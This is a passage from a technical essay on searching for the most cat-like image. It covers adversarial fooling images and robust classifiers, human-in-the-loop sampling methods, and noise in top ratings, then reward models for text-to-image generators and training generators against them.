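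Many of the patterns repeated the same element. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the score often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. Earlier work on feature visualisation, which makes images to show what a network responds to, had produced pictures with a fox's ears scattered across them. The same effect probably explains the cats with three faces and five eyes, since training on photographs of real cats does little to teach a classifier to lower an image's score for extra eyes.

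Cats and dogs were among the hardest labels to fake. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet, has an unusually large number of cat and dog pictures, so the network may have learned these animals better. ImageNet also splits them into many breeds, and since the probabilities of all the labels must add up to 1, an image has to score high for one breed and low for similar breeds. This second difficulty would do little to prevent faking in the cat test, because a tester who wants any cat would add the cat breeds' probabilities together, and an image would no longer need to score low for the other cat breeds.

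Two obvious fixes helped only partly. Averaging the scores of three networks still left 231 labels with images that scored 90% or more. Retraining AlexNet with 9,000 of the fooling images under their own label cut the typical best score from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also gave that label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made by the same kind of pattern generator. It had learned to detect the generator's style at least as much as nonsense. Fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference for a simpler network that classified handwritten digits.

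### Classifiers that resist small changes

A more successful repair changes what the classifier learns from. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter how a classifier labels it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. Robust training minimises the loss after an opponent has made the worst small change δ it can find:

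average over training images of  max over small δ of  loss(*x* + δ, label)

A classifier trained this way can't rely on faint patterns that the opponent could erase or forge. A search therefore has to make visible changes to the image to raise the classifier's cat score by much.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used such a classifier to make pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. For each label, they drew a blurry random starting image with roughly the colours and layout of that label's photographs, then changed it to raise its score for the label while keeping it within a fixed distance of the starting image. The results were varied and recognisable, even though the classifier labelled only 45% of ordinary test photographs correctly. It guided the search better than more accurate classifiers had, which fits the earlier point that average accuracy is a poor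 measure of a scorer's worst mistakes.

Santurkar and colleagues' measurements include a small case of Goodhart's law. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across the set. On ImageNet, the robust method scored 259, while BigGAN, then the leading generator, scored 233. But on a second measure, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, the robust method scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain the gap by saying that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to raise the confidence of other classifiers too. Anyone who judged the cat test with a second classifier would have the same problem.

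Both results are old, and the usual scorer is now CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction, so it can score an image against any text, including "the most cat-like image possible". *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes a procedure widely used for art and design, which is to freeze CLIP's weights, score the image, and use the gradient of that score to adjust the image. The 2014 work used the same kind of gradient ascent.

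Maximising a machine's score can now produce pictures that people recognise, but the search still needs restraints. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) reports images optimised against three CLIP models at once, with extra captions added to or subtracted from the score. One subtracted caption is "Optical Character Recognition", which discourages writing in the picture, presumably because the word "cat" in large letters would match a caption about cats. Another is "multiple exposure", which stops the search from stacking several pictures, a problem that looks closely related to the extra faces. Other artists and engineers restrict the canvas so that the search can move only pen strokes or simple shapes, which can't form fine static.

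### Letting people choose

Gradient ascent is impractical when people do the scoring. Measuring the gradient for a single step would take 196,608 comparisons, each between two pictures that look identical. A search that uses people's judgments has to make bigger changes and far fewer of them.

The simplest method is best-of-*n* selection, which makes *n* images and keeps the one that people score highest. It takes *n* judgments if each image gets one rating, or *n* − 1 if people compare the images in pairs in a knockout tournament. A tournament of 1,000 images would take one tasker about 50 minutes at three seconds a choice. Returns diminish quickly as *n* grows, though. If cat-likeness follows a bell curve and nobody makes mistakes, the best of 10 images is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. The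 method also can't find anything that isn't among the candidates.

Interactive evolution breeds new candidates from the ones people choose. Picbreeder, a website built for this, shows users a screen of patterns and makes variations on whichever ones they select. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues call the approach a natural choice where the goal is subjective or hard to state formally. Judging takes little effort because one glance covers a whole screen. In 15 rounds of 20 pictures each, a person would see 300 pictures and make only 15 decisions.

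Picbreeder also offers the closest thing to a direct comparison between people and a classifier, because Nguyen and colleagues took their second, pattern-making version of evolution from the same family of methods. The patterns came to look like recognisable things when people did the selecting, but became unrecognisable when a classifier did. AlexNet's top label for the people's images often matched the name the user had chosen. This is good evidence that the pattern generator didn't cause the classifier's strange images.

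Picbreeder is weaker evidence that people could breed a cat on request, because its users selected what they liked and could keep evolving a promising shape before deciding what to call it. The site also had many users and a long time to produce images. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images over seven years.

Paid workers can also supply the choices. *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation* found that their effort achieved more when a computer first used a formula for visual interest to generate a varied set of images. In the cat test, a classifier could do this first round, but the workers would never see any cats it rejected.

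Preference-based Bayesian optimisation aims to learn more from each choice. The tester describes images by a few adjustable quantities, such as ear length and face width, and fits a statistical model that estimates how cat-like every combination is and how uncertain each estimate is. The computer then shows a pair of images that includes a promising or poorly understood combination, a tasker chooses one, and the model is updated. With up to about ten quantities, a search can realistically be done with a few dozen to a few hundred choices. The number of choices needed rises steeply as quantities are added, and the method is no use for raw pixels. The search also depends on the model's estimates for pictures nobody has seen, so the tester has to show people the image the model scores highest before trusting that score.

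### Markov chain Monte Carlo with People

All these methods look for the best image. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, use almost the same task to find the range of things a person counts as cats. A person sees the current image *x* and a proposed variation *x*′ and chooses the one that is a cat. The chosen image becomes the current one, and the computer proposes another variation. The sequence of current images is a Markov chain, meaning that each image depends only on the one before it.

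Write *p*(*x*) for the probability of image *x* in the person's own category of cats, the P(*x* | cat) of earlier sections. Suppose the person picks the proposal with probability

A(*x* → *x*′) = *p*(*x*′) / (*p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*′))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with *p* in place of the exponentiated score. Suppose also that proposals are symmetric, so that the computer is as likely to propose *x*′ when the current image is *x* as the reverse. Call that probability *q*. Now imagine a huge number of chains running side by side, with their current images spread out exactly according to *p*. In the next step, the share of chains that move from *x* to *x*′ is

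*p*(*x*) · *q* · A(*x* → *x*′) = *q* · *p*(*x*) · *p*(*x*′) / (*p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*′))

Swapping *x* and *x*′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so just as many chains move from *x*′ to *x*, a property called detailed balance. Since this holds for every pair of images, the moves cancel and the distribution of chains stays equal to *p*. If the proposals can eventually lead from any image to any other, a single chain will also converge to *p* wherever it starts, and its later images are samples from the person's category.

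Suppose there are only two images, a tabby and a lynx, and the tabby is three times as probable in someone's idea of a cat. The computer always proposes the one that isn't current. Under the formula, the person picks the tabby three times out of four, so the chain spends three-quarters of its time there. The chain still returns to the lynx, as it should if the lynx is a less typical cat rather than not a cat at all. If the person always picked the tabby, the chain would reach it and stay there.

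The method therefore needs people to pick the less likely image at a particular rate, and it isn't obvious that they do. Sanborn and Griffiths assume that a person believes one image comes from the category and the other from somewhere else. If the two images are about equally likely to have come from somewhere else, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*′)) of being the cat. But someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would pick the likelier image every time. The method requires "probability matching", in which a person who is 75% sure of an answer gives it 75% of the time. People do this in some experiments, but motivated people pick the likelier answer more consistently.

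The method still works if people choose more consistently than the choice formula predicts. Each *p* in the formula then gets an exponent γ greater than 1, and the same derivation shows that the chain samples from a distribution proportional to *p*^γ. The peaks stay in the same places, but the spread around them shrinks. With γ = 5, the tabby's three-to-one advantage becomes 243 to one.

The assumption about "somewhere else" worries me more. If people think one image is much more likely than the other to show something other than a cat, they will in effect divide *p*(*x*) by how common *x* is among images of other things. The chain then drifts towards images that are distinctive of cats, which is the same problem as with the classifier. Keeping the two images similar makes this bias small in each choice, but it can add up over a long chain.

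### Fish, giraffes and stick-figure cats

Sanborn and Griffiths first tested the method on a category whose distribution they knew. They taught people to tell fish-farm fish from ocean fish by height, with the farm fish's heights following a bell curve. They then ran chains by asking which of two fish came from the farm. The chains recovered the average height well but overestimated the spread, possibly because people saw the heights imprecisely or chose less consistently than the formula assumes. The researchers excluded eight of their 50 participants because the chains hadn't converged, so anyone testing the method should expect slightly worse results than those published.

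Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin then turned to animals, in an experiment reported in full in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2010). Eight people worked with rotating stick figures defined by nine quantities, including neck length, head length, tail angle and foot spread. In separate sessions they looked for a giraffe, a horse, a cat and a dog. Each session took up to an hour and a half. Its 999 choices were split among three chains that began from very different figures. The researchers discarded the first 250 steps of each chain as warm-up.

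The averages of the remaining figures generally looked like the right animals. The cats had the longest tails, the shortest heads and the narrowest stance. The categories were also tiny parts of the space of possible figures. One person's cats filled about 0.00003 of it, so someone viewing random figures would see about one cat in 33,000. At three seconds per figure, that would take nearly 28 hours. The true share is probably larger, since Sanborn and colleagues measured it by wrapping a surface around a limited number of samples. Even so, people rating random figures would have spent nearly all their time on figures that weren't cats, while the chains found the cats in under a thousand choices.

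The chains did badly for cats in the only direct test of quality. The same eight people had also sorted random figures into the four animals, and the researchers averaged the figures put under each name. They then asked 80 new people whether this average or the chains' average was the better animal. Of these, 99% chose the chains' average for giraffes, 73% for horses and 69% for dogs, but only 25% for cats.

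One possible reason is that an average may not resemble any of the things averaged. Tail angle showed hints of several peaks for some of the animals, and if half of the cats hold their tails up and half down, the average cat has a tail sticking straight out. Sanborn and colleagues don't establish whether that happened here. Whatever the cause, a tester who wants a good cat from the chains should show people actual samples instead of the average.

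Stick figures are much simpler than photographs. Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo*, adapted the method to large databases of existing images. This removes the need for adjustable quantities, but the search can again find only pictures that somebody has already collected.

### Sliders, and the step from sampling to maximising

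A choice between two pictures conveys at most one bit of information. In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues replaced the choice with a slider. The slider controls one quantity while the others stay fixed, and the person moves it to the position where the image best matches the word. The next person adjusts the next quantity in the resulting image, and after the last quantity the cycle starts again. If people choose each position with probability proportional to *p*^γ, the chain again samples from *p*^γ.

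The researchers compared the two methods on colours. Participants searched for colours that matched eight words, including "lavender" and "eggshell", and a new group rated how well the results fitted. The slider method improved faster and ended with higher ratings. Ratings rose further when each step used the average of ten people's slider positions. The slider method still did better when the researchers gave the older method extra time, different step sizes and different questions.

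The experiment most relevant to the cat test used faces. The researchers used StyleGAN, an image generator trained on photographs of faces, with ten sliders that each changed a face in some broad way. People adjusted the sliders to make faces look "serious", "youthful" and so on, and the researchers averaged five people's settings at each step. One pass through the ten sliders, about 50 settings in total, was enough to produce faces that a separate group rated highly.

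That is a remarkably small number of human judgments, and the generator is much of the reason. Harrison and colleagues kept each quantity within two standard deviations of its average, so every slider position shows a more or less normal face and people never had to search through static. Using a generator of cat pictures in the same way would make the test too easy, because a person could leave the sliders alone and still end up with a cat. A generator that covers all kinds of pictures would be a fairer starting point, but ten sliders couldn't steer it very precisely. The faces also reflected the generator's biases, including a prevalence of white faces.

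A language model can also take the person's place in these experiments. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) ran this kind of chain with GPT-4 setting the colours and compared the samples with human ones. This is useful for studying the model, but it also means that taskers who secretly use AI are as much of a problem here as in ordinary ratings.

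Both of these methods sample a category, and samples are usually far from its peak. Suppose a person's cats follow a bell curve in each of nine independent quantities. The most typical cat has the average value of all nine, but nearly every sample is slightly off on most of them. The usual distance from the peak is therefore about three standard deviations, and only about one sample in 1,800 comes within one standard deviation of it. Even a chain that works perfectly will show the tester many slightly odd cats and hardly ever the most typical one. When Harrison and colleagues had people adjust musical chords to sound pleasant, listeners rated the peaks of the fitted distribution higher than the raw samples.

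Averaging moves a chain towards the peak. If slider settings scatter around the best position in a bell curve, the average of ten has a tenth of the variance, the same effect as raising *p* to the tenth power. The tester can therefore start with single settings, which explore widely, and average over more people as the chain goes on. With enough averaging, the chain simply maximises *p*(*x*), one slider at a time. It can then get stuck, because a chain that accepts only improvements may settle on a good tabby and never cross the worse images between it and a better Siamese. Because *p*(*x*) measures typicality, finding a caricature that people rate above every real cat will require asking them a different question.

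### Why the top-rated image disappoints

A search that maximises a score tends to pick images that scored well partly by luck, as in the earlier example with small, independent scoring errors. A single tasker's rating can be much noisier than the scores in that example.

Suppose the bell curves and the average image at zero stay the same, but the errors vary as much as true cat-likeness does, each with a variance of 1. One tasker rates each of 1,000 images. The two variances add, so the ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating will be about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Half of the variance in the ratings is error, so on average half of any unusually high rating is also error, and the top-rated image's true value is about 2.3. The best image in the pool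 has a true value of about 3.2, and the search has most likely missed it.

Averaging *m* ratings for each image cuts the error variance to 1/*m*, and the winner's expected true value becomes 3.24 / √(1 + 1/*m*). With ten ratings per image, that is about 3.1, and the winner's average rating is about 3.4. The tester gets a much better cat image than with single ratings, and its rating is closer to its true value. This takes 10,000 ratings instead of 1,000, but using them to rate 10,000 images once each would be worse, because the winner would have a rating of 5.4 and a true value of about 2.7.

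Working in two rounds takes even fewer ratings. The first round collects one rating for each of the 1,000 images. The second collects 20 new ratings for each of the top 50 and picks the winner from the new ratings alone. This takes 2,000 ratings in total and gives a winner with a true value of about 3.1, as good as rating every image ten times. Luck inflated the top images' first-round ratings, but those ratings only had to be good enough to get the best images into the top 50.

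The same problem can affect searches that improve one image step by step. If the current best image keeps the rating that earned it that position, one lucky score can block better candidates for a long time. Showing people the current best image and the new candidate side by side avoids this, because people judge the current best again in every comparison.

The second round needs new people as well as new ratings, because some of what this example counts as error is one person's taste. A tasker who loves ginger cats and gave one a 10 will probably give it another 10 next week, which doesn't show how it looks to anyone else. The winner's second-round average is also slightly too high, by about 0.15 in this example, because the tester picked the winner for its high average. A tester who wants to publish a score for the most cat-like image should therefore show the winner to a third group, whose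 ratings had no part in choosing it.

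## Replacing the taskers with a model that predicts their ratings

Taskers can look carefully at the last fifty candidates of a search, but they can't rate every image when a computer makes hundreds of thousands. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained an image generator in 150 rounds and scored 1,152 new images in each, or 172,800 in all. Having twenty taskers look at every image for three seconds each would take 2,880 hours of work and cost about $29,000 at $10 an hour, and the training would have to pause 150 times for their ratings. Ban and colleagues ran more than a dozen such trainings with different scoring rules, for a total of over two million images.

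The usual answer is to have people rate a sample of images and leave the rest to a reward model trained on those ratings.

### How human choices become a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns a number. To build one, engineers gather prompts, often ones that people have typed into a public image generator, and make two or more images from each. People look at the images in pairs and choose. The engineers then take a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect pictures with text, and attach a small network that condenses its internal numbers into a single score, *r*. The vision-language model is the backbone of the reward model. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

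loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

σ converts the score gap between the two images into the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would choose the first. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the image the person chose. A reward model computes the score from the image itself, so it can score images that nobody has seen, whereas a plain Bradley-Terry fit can only score images that people have compared.

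Suppose the prompt is "a cat on a windowsill" and a tasker chose image A over image B, but the half-trained model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0. The gap is −0.6, so the model gives the tasker's choice a probability of σ(−0.6), about 0.354, and the loss is −ln 0.354, or 1.04. The size of the loss's slope determines how hard training pushes A's score up and B's down, and it equals one minus that probability, here about 0.65. After many such steps, A might score 1.5 and B 0.4. The probability is then 0.75, the loss is 0.29, and the push has weakened to 0.25.

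The best gap depends on how much people disagree. If three-quarters of them would choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3, about 1.10, because a wider gap adds more loss on the dissenting choices than it removes on the others. But datasets often don't show how divided people are about a given pair. *FestDPO* (2026) reports that the data behind HPSv2, a well-known reward model, contain about 798,000 choices over 434,000 pairs, fewer than two per pair. The model has to estimate the disagreement from similar pairs.

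*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) includes uncertainty in the score. Its model gives each image a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single number. To predict which of two images a rater will choose, it averages the probability over both curves. If the mean scores differ by 2 and the curves have no spread, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring image is 0.88. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1, it falls to about 0.82. The model can therefore reduce its loss on pairs that raters disagree about by widening the curves, without changing either mean score.

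### Whose choices the models learned from

LAION, a group that publishes open image datasets, released the oldest of these scorers, an aesthetic predictor, in 2022. It estimates how attractive people would find a picture and ignores any prompt.

Three models from 2023 learned from paired choices instead. ImageReward used choices made by annotators. PickScore used choices made by members of the public, which *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected through a web application that generated images from users' own prompts. Users could also declare a tie, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) notes. Anonymous identifiers let researchers group the choices by person. HPSv2 used annotators again and covered more kinds of image generator.

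Ma and colleagues screened their raters for HPSv3 much more strictly. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and would-be raters had to match the artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs, a test that favours people who share the artists' taste. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair on its looks, fit to the prompt and overall coherence, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the verdict were used for training. The rest of the data came from users of the image generator Midjourney, who had picked one image out of four.

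The reward models of 2026 differ mainly in what they add to this. *HPSv3++* (2026) contributes 212,000 new pairs, with separate judgments of fit to the prompt and beauty. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, which is closer to a cat search, since that compares one generator's cats with each other. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reuses the HPSv3 training mixture without collecting new choices, but replaces the vision-language backbone with an image generator, on the theory that a network able to draw a convincing picture must represent what makes it convincing. The resulting model beat HPSv3 on all four test sets, by at most two points. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on about five million Arena votes.

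In the table, "history" marks models from before 2025. Accuracy is the share of held-out choices that a model predicts correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracy figures come from Yang and colleagues' comparison, except those for HPSv3++, which come from its developers. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets behind HPSv2 and HPSv3.

| Model | Who rated | What they judged | Choices | Accuracy on its own kind of data | Accuracy on HPDv3 | Agreement between raters |
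| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION predictor, 2022 (history) | People scoring single pictures | Attractiveness, without a prompt | No pairs | – | 59.9% | – |
| ImageReward, 2023 (history) | Annotators | Preferred image for a prompt | 137,000 | 65.1% | 58.6% | – |
| PickScore, 2023 (history) | Users of a web application | Preferred image for their own prompt | 584,000 | 70.5% | 65.6% | – |
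| HPSv2, 2023 (history) | Annotators | Preferred image for a prompt | 798,000 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 59.9% |
| HPSv3, 2025 | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | Preferred image for a prompt | 1.17 million | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| HPSv3++, 2026 | New annotators, added to HPSv3's | Fit to the prompt; beauty | 212,000 new | 88.1% for fit, 79.1% for beauty | 86.7% | – |
| DiT-Reward, 2026 | As for HPSv3 | As for HPSv3 | None new | 77.6% | 77.6% | 76.5% |
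| Arena reward model, 2026 | Arena voters | Preferred image for a prompt | About 5 million | – | – | – |

### Reading the accuracy figures

HPSv3 predicts held-out choices about as often as its raters agreed with each other, and HPSv2's accuracy seems to exceed its raters' agreement rate by more than 23 points. A model can do this without judging images better than people do. Suppose 75% of people would choose the same image in every pair. Two people picked at random would then agree 62.5% of the time. A model that always picks the more popular image would match one random person 75% of the time and the majority of nine people 95% of the time, so its score depends on whether the test uses individual choices or majority votes.

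Removing difficult pairs raises the figure too. HPSv3++ discarded a human choice whenever both an AI judge and the older HPSv3 disagreed with it. This cut the number of pairs judged on fit to the prompt from 145,000 to 95,000. Some of the discarded choices were surely careless, but a third is a lot to dismiss as mistakes. The test pairs come from those that remained. If the model got every discarded pair wrong, its accuracy on the full set would be about 58% instead of 88.1%. The true figure is presumably between the two.

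Reported scores for the same reward model on the same test can differ. *HPSv3++* lists 72.2% for HPSv3 on the *Pick-a-Pic* test choices, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 65.1% using the released model. The original test set has only 500 examples, and sampling error alone is about four points either way, so differences of a point or two between reward models on this test mean very little.

### Preferred is not the same as cat-like

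Nearly all of these datasets record which image people preferred for a prompt. If the prompt is "a cat" and both images clearly show cats, people will choose by lighting, pose and sharpness, and the reward model will learn to do the same. It learns to tell cats from other things only from pairs where one image doesn't show a cat, and good generators rarely fail at such an easy prompt.

Much of people's preference between images has nothing to do with the prompt. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the LAION predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input, predicts 76.8% of the HPDv2 choices. CLIP, which only compares image and text, predicts 65.1%.

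Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested a neglected part of scoring by keeping the image fixed and changing the caption. A good scorer should score the accurate caption above a slightly wrong one. When the wrong caption swapped one object or attribute for another, HPSv3 got 78.2% right and the much older CLIP got 85.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model with no preference training, got 95.4% when asked whether each picture was "a good image of" the caption.

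Su and colleagues conclude that learning preferences reduces a backbone's ability to understand pictures. Their comparison of HPSv3 with its backbone may overstate the loss, because they take the backbone to be Qwen2.5-VL, while Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL. But Su and colleagues saw the same loss when they trained a smaller model themselves. To counter it, they add training pairs that share one image but have different captions. For the cat test, such a pair might show the cat-shaped cake with the captions "a cat" and "a cake in the shape of a cat".

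They explain the remedy by splitting an image's score into its average over all prompts, which is roughly its general attractiveness, and whatever this particular prompt adds. Suppose a plain tabby has an average of 1.0 and gains 2.0 from the prompt "a cat", while a beautiful fox at sunset has an average of 3.0 and gains only 0.5. The fox wins by 3.5 to 3.0. If a tester subtracted the averages, the tabby would win by 2.0 to 0.5. But a garbled picture also has a low average, because it looks bad under every prompt. Subtracting it would remove the penalty for being garbled, so a three-faced cat might score very well. A classifier has the same problem because it divides by P(*x*).

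A cleaner solution is to ask taskers which of two images looks more like a cat and train a model on their answers. At three seconds per choice and $10 an hour, 100,000 choices would cost about $830. Ban and colleagues' results suggest that 100,000 is a useful number. The generator they trained beat its untrained version in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had learned from 10,000 votes, in 60.7% with 100,000 and in 64.2% with the full set. An AI judge decided those comparisons, and the votes were about preference, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many choices a cat-likeness model would need.

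### General vision-language models as raters

A tester can also skip the training and ask a general vision-language model. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking on MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences. When shown both images together, Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched people's preference 70.8% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did so 59.4% of the time. When the models scored each image separately, these figures fell to 36.6% and 26.5%.

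Most of that drop comes from ties. Counting a tie as half right brings the figures back to 62.1% and 58.0%, which implies that Gemini gave both images the same score in about half of the pairs and Qwen in about 63%. Taskers who answer yes or no also produce ties when both images show a good tabby.

Showing the model both images avoids ties but introduces a bias towards one position. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which of two photographs was more interesting, then swapped the photographs and asked again. In 36% of pairs it chose whichever came second. On the remaining pairs it agreed with the majority of five Mechanical Turk workers 66.2% of the time, or 73.8% where at least four of the five agreed. Newer models may be less biased, but asking in both orders takes little extra work, and Ban and colleagues still do it.

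GPT-4o's answers also varied far less than the workers'. At least four of its five answers matched on 95.5% of pairs, while at least four of five workers agreed on 56.3%. Abdullahu and Grabner also had GPT-4o answer as eight personas, each a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. All eight gave identical answers on the 116 pairs that remained after the order check. Twenty answers from one model therefore can't show how divided people are over a picture such as the cartoon cat.

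### Scoring by written criteria

The score of an ordinary reward model comes without reasons. Kao and colleagues' method produces a list of written criteria, called a rubric, with a weight for each. It works as follows:

1. Choose 256 pairs for which people's preferences are known.
2. Show a vision-language model each pair and the human choice, have it explain the choice, and turn the explanations into general criteria.
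3. Have a judge model check every image against every criterion, taking the probability it gives to "yes" as the score.
4. Find the weights that best predict the human choices, with a penalty on the total weight that pushes useless criteria to zero. Keep the criteria with the largest positive weights.
5. Collect pairs that the weighted list still ranks wrongly, write new criteria to explain them, and repeat from step 3.

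To score an image, the method multiplies the judge's probability for each statement by that statement's weight and adds the results. Suppose the list for cats contained "the animal has exactly one face", with weight 0.8, and "the proportions are those of a cat", with weight 1.2. A tabby with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9 scores 1.84, and a three-faced cat with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 scores 0.92. From the gap of 0.92, the method predicts that about 71% of people would choose the tabby. Anyone who thinks that is too low can inspect the weights to see which one to question.

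The criteria made scoring one image at a time workable. On MMRB2, they raised Gemini from 36.6% to 71.4%, barely above the 70.8% it reached by comparing the images directly without any list. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 62.5%, ahead of HPSv3 at 59.4%, but on held-out choices from HPSv3's own dataset it reached only 63.9%, while HPSv3 reached 74.0%. Written criteria therefore seem to work better on new material but match a particular group's choices less closely. The figure of 256 pairs also slightly understates how much data the method relies on, since Kao and colleagues used an existing reward model to help select them.

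Ban and colleagues use a different checklist for every prompt. A language model split 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes/no questions, and an image's score is the share answered "yes". If the answer to "is there a cat?" is no, the question about the cat's colour also counts as a no. Nobody audited the questions by hand, which would matter a good deal in a cat search. A reasonable-sounding question such as "Are two pointed ears visible?" penalises a picture of a cat curled up asleep. A picture can also satisfy every item on a short list without looking much like a cat.

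### Why held-out accuracy is not enough for a search

The held-out choices used to test a model usually come from the same generators, prompts and raters as the training choices. A search moves towards whatever scores highest, so it doesn't stay among such images. HPSv3's accuracy fell from 74.0% on its own kind of data to 59.4% on MMRB2, which shows how much accuracy can depend on the source of the images, although some of the MMRB2 pairs may be harder for people too.

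The training loss only compares images in the data, so it does little to control the scores of other images. Suppose that in every training picture the eyes fill between 4% and 8% of the cat's face, and people tend to prefer larger eyes. A model that adds half a point for each extra percentage point will predict those choices well, both in training and on held-out pictures with eyes in the same range. It will also score a face 11 points higher if the eyes fill 30% of it than if they fill 8%, and the held-out pairs won't reveal this because none of them include eyes that large.

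Rare mistakes are hard to find even within the usual range. If the model badly overrates one image in 10,000, a test of 500 pairs has only about a 10% chance of including one, and getting that pair wrong would lower the accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, a run like Ban and colleagues' would still produce about 17 badly overrated images.

A reward model is also a neural network, so gradient ascent works on it as it does on a classifier. Ban and colleagues slightly altered the colours of their training images and added faint noise to make the score less sensitive to such details. They still found that the score could keep rising after the pictures had stopped improving, and Yang and colleagues found the same with DiT-Reward.

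To prepare its model for the shift, *HPSv3++* trains it on images from generators at several stages of their own training. As the generator changes, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for a group of such images falls from 1.07 to 0.82, while that of HPSv3++'s scores rises from 1.23 to 2.67. But the developers trained HPSv3++ to spread its scores out, and nobody had rated those images, so the wider spread doesn't show that the order is right. A tester with some budget left would do better to show taskers the images the search has just found, add their choices to the training data, and search again with the updated model.

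## Training an image generator against the ratings

A tester with a good reward model can generate thousands of cat pictures and keep the one with the highest score, but has to repeat the search for every new picture. The alternative is to train the generator on the scores, so that people would probably rate the first picture it produces highly. The generator still samples, but the ratings now shape the distribution it samples from. The more strongly the training optimizes for the score, the closer each sample comes to what a search for the highest score would return.

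### How a generator builds a picture in steps

Most of this work uses diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real images and have a neural network learn to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again, typically around 50 times. Each time the network estimates what to take away, given the prompt and the current noisy picture, and the computer usually adds a little fresh noise. Each step is then a random draw from a bell curve:

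*x*ₜ₋₁ is drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(*x*ₜ, *t*, prompt) and standard deviation σₜ

The images are numbered from *x*₅₀, which is pure noise, down to *x*₀, the finished picture. Training can treat each draw as an action, like a move in a game, and the finished picture's reward as the result of the game. The probability of a single action is easy to calculate because it comes from a bell curve, but the probability of the finished picture is hard to calculate because countless sequences of noise could have led to it. The training methods below differ largely in how they get round this problem.

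### Imitating the better pictures

The simplest method has the generator imitate its own best work. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, had Stable Diffusion make about 27,500 pictures from prompts that specify a number, a colour or a background, such as "two green dogs on the table". People marked each picture good or bad. A reward model learned to predict the marks, and the generator then trained to make this loss small:

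loss = average of −*r*(*x*) · ln *p*(*x*) over generated pictures + λ · average of −ln *p*(*x*) over ordinary captioned pictures

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the generator produces *x*, and λ sets the weight of the ordinary pictures. A generated picture with a predicted rating of 0.9 has three times as much weight in training as one with 0.3. Engineers can't calculate ln *p*(*x*) exactly for a diffusion model, so they substitute the network's error when it removes noise from *x*. The ordinary pictures keep the generator from overfitting to a small set of its own output. Stable Diffusion's score on the measure that compares generated images with photographs, where lower is better, rose from 14.0 to 21.0 without the ordinary pictures and to 16.8 with them.

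This training method needs only a fixed set of pictures and one score for each. After training, nine raters compared the trained generator with the original on each of 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the trained generator's pictures matched the prompt better. At least seven preferred the original's image quality in 15% of comparisons and the trained generator's in 10%.

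Lee and colleagues also tried using the reward model without training the generator. They had the original generator make 16 pictures per prompt and kept the four with the highest scores. The selected pictures beat a random four by at least seven votes in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. When raters compared the trained generator's pictures directly with the selected ones, the trained generator did better on matching the prompt, by 20% to 10%, but worse on quality, by 3% to 20%. Its main advantage was speed, since it doesn't have to make 16 pictures to deliver four.

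### Passing the gradient back into the generator

Gradient ascent on a single image uses the reward model's gradient to change the pixels. The same calculation can continue backwards through the steps that produced the picture and show how each of the generator's weights affected the score. The update is then

weights ← weights + η · (gradient of *r*(*x*₀) with respect to the weights)

with η for the step size, as before.

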